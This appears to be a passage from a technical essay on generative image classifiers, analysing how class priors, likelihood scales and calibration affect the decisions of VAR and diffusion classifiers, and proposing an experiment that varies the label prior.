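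Training gives developers little protection against such errors. Since p(x) is at least p(y) p(x|y), the correct label can raise an image's log-likelihood above that of a model without labels by at most

log p(x|y) − log p(x) ≤ −log p(y).

For 1,000 equally common classes, the limit is log 1,000, or about 6.9, which is less than 0.3% of the 2,484 above. A model can therefore achieve almost the best possible likelihood while making poor use of the label. Chen and colleagues cite *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya et al., 2020) for the observation that models trained by maximum likelihood can underuse class information.

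Larger VAR models generated better images but classified them less accurately. From the smallest model to the largest, FID improved from 12.0 to 5.3, while classification accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. The larger models predicted the tokens well even under a wrong label. Fine-tuning on right and wrong labels helped, but accuracy still fell from 88.7% for the smallest model to 71.6% for the largest. Size does not always reduce accuracy, since enlarging the any-order model of Sudakov and colleagues raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 81.3%.

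How often a prior could change a decision depends on the distribution of the differences in log-likelihood between the two most probable classes. Neither group reports this distribution, but two of their experiments suggest that the log-likelihoods are unstable at the scale of these differences. When Chen and colleagues added noise to an image's compressed representation, 69% of the tokens changed, although the image looked the same. Averaging over ten such versions raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%, so these changes must have affected many decisions.

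Sudakov and colleagues compared two ways of combining 20 token orders. Averaging the log-likelihoods gave 81.3% accuracy, while averaging the likelihoods and then taking the logarithm gave 76.0%. The two methods give almost the same result when the log-likelihoods are similar across orders. If two orders give −1,000 and −1,010, the first method gives −1,005 and the second −1,000.7, because the order with the higher likelihood dominates the second average. The difference in accuracy suggests that an image's log-likelihood often varies by several units between orders, about as much as prior odds of 100 to 1 would add. Part of this variation is common to all labels and cancels when they are compared, so the differences between classes are probably more stable.

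Accuracy also limits how large the score differences can be in a calibrated classifier. If two classes are equally common and their scores differ by more than 4.6, a calibrated classifier is right more than 99% of the time. The diffusion model for CelebA had a balanced accuracy of about 90% early in training. If it was calibrated, the difference must have been below 4.6 for at least 18% of a balanced test set to account for that many errors, and a prior of 100 to 1 could have changed many decisions. If nearly all the differences were much larger, the classifier gave near-certain probability to a wrong answer on about one image in ten, and the prior would have changed almost no decisions. A plot of the differences would show which is true.

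### A diffusion score has no fixed unit

For diffusion classifiers, it is unclear how much weight log p(y) should get. Adding it to the diffusion score is correct only if that score is a log-likelihood, which requires the right weight λ_t for each noise level. Sudakov and colleagues tested these weights on ImageNet with two diffusion models and got accuracies of 66.3% and 63.2%. Weighting all noise levels equally raised the accuracies to 75.1% and 68.5%. Most diffusion classifiers therefore use equal weights, and their score is no longer a log-likelihood on any known scale.

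Whether a program sums or averages the squared errors can change which label it chooses. The compressed images in Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiments consist of 4,096 numbers. Suppose the average squared error per number is 0.250 under a rare label and 0.251 under a common one, and the common label is ten times as frequent, which adds 2.3 to its score. A program that averages the errors gets a difference of only 0.001, so it chooses the common label. A program that sums them gets a difference of 4.1, which exceeds 2.3, so it chooses the rare label. With a uniform prior, both programs would choose the same label, so the usual tests do not reveal the problem.

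The remedy is calibration, as for an overconfident discriminative network. Temperature scaling, with a factor s chosen on validation data, gives

p(y|x) ∝ p(y) exp(−s × error under y).

Replacing p(y) then becomes meaningful, but the generative classifier now depends on calibration as much as a discriminative one does.

No published experiment appears to have varied the label prior of a diffusion classifier while keeping p(x|y) fixed. Such a test would take little more compute than an ordinary evaluation, because the errors under each label do not depend on the label frequencies. Researchers could calculate these errors once, then resample the test images at ratios from 1:1 to 100:1. At each ratio, they could compare a uniform prior with the true one, with and without calibration, and apply prior correction to a discriminative network on the same images.
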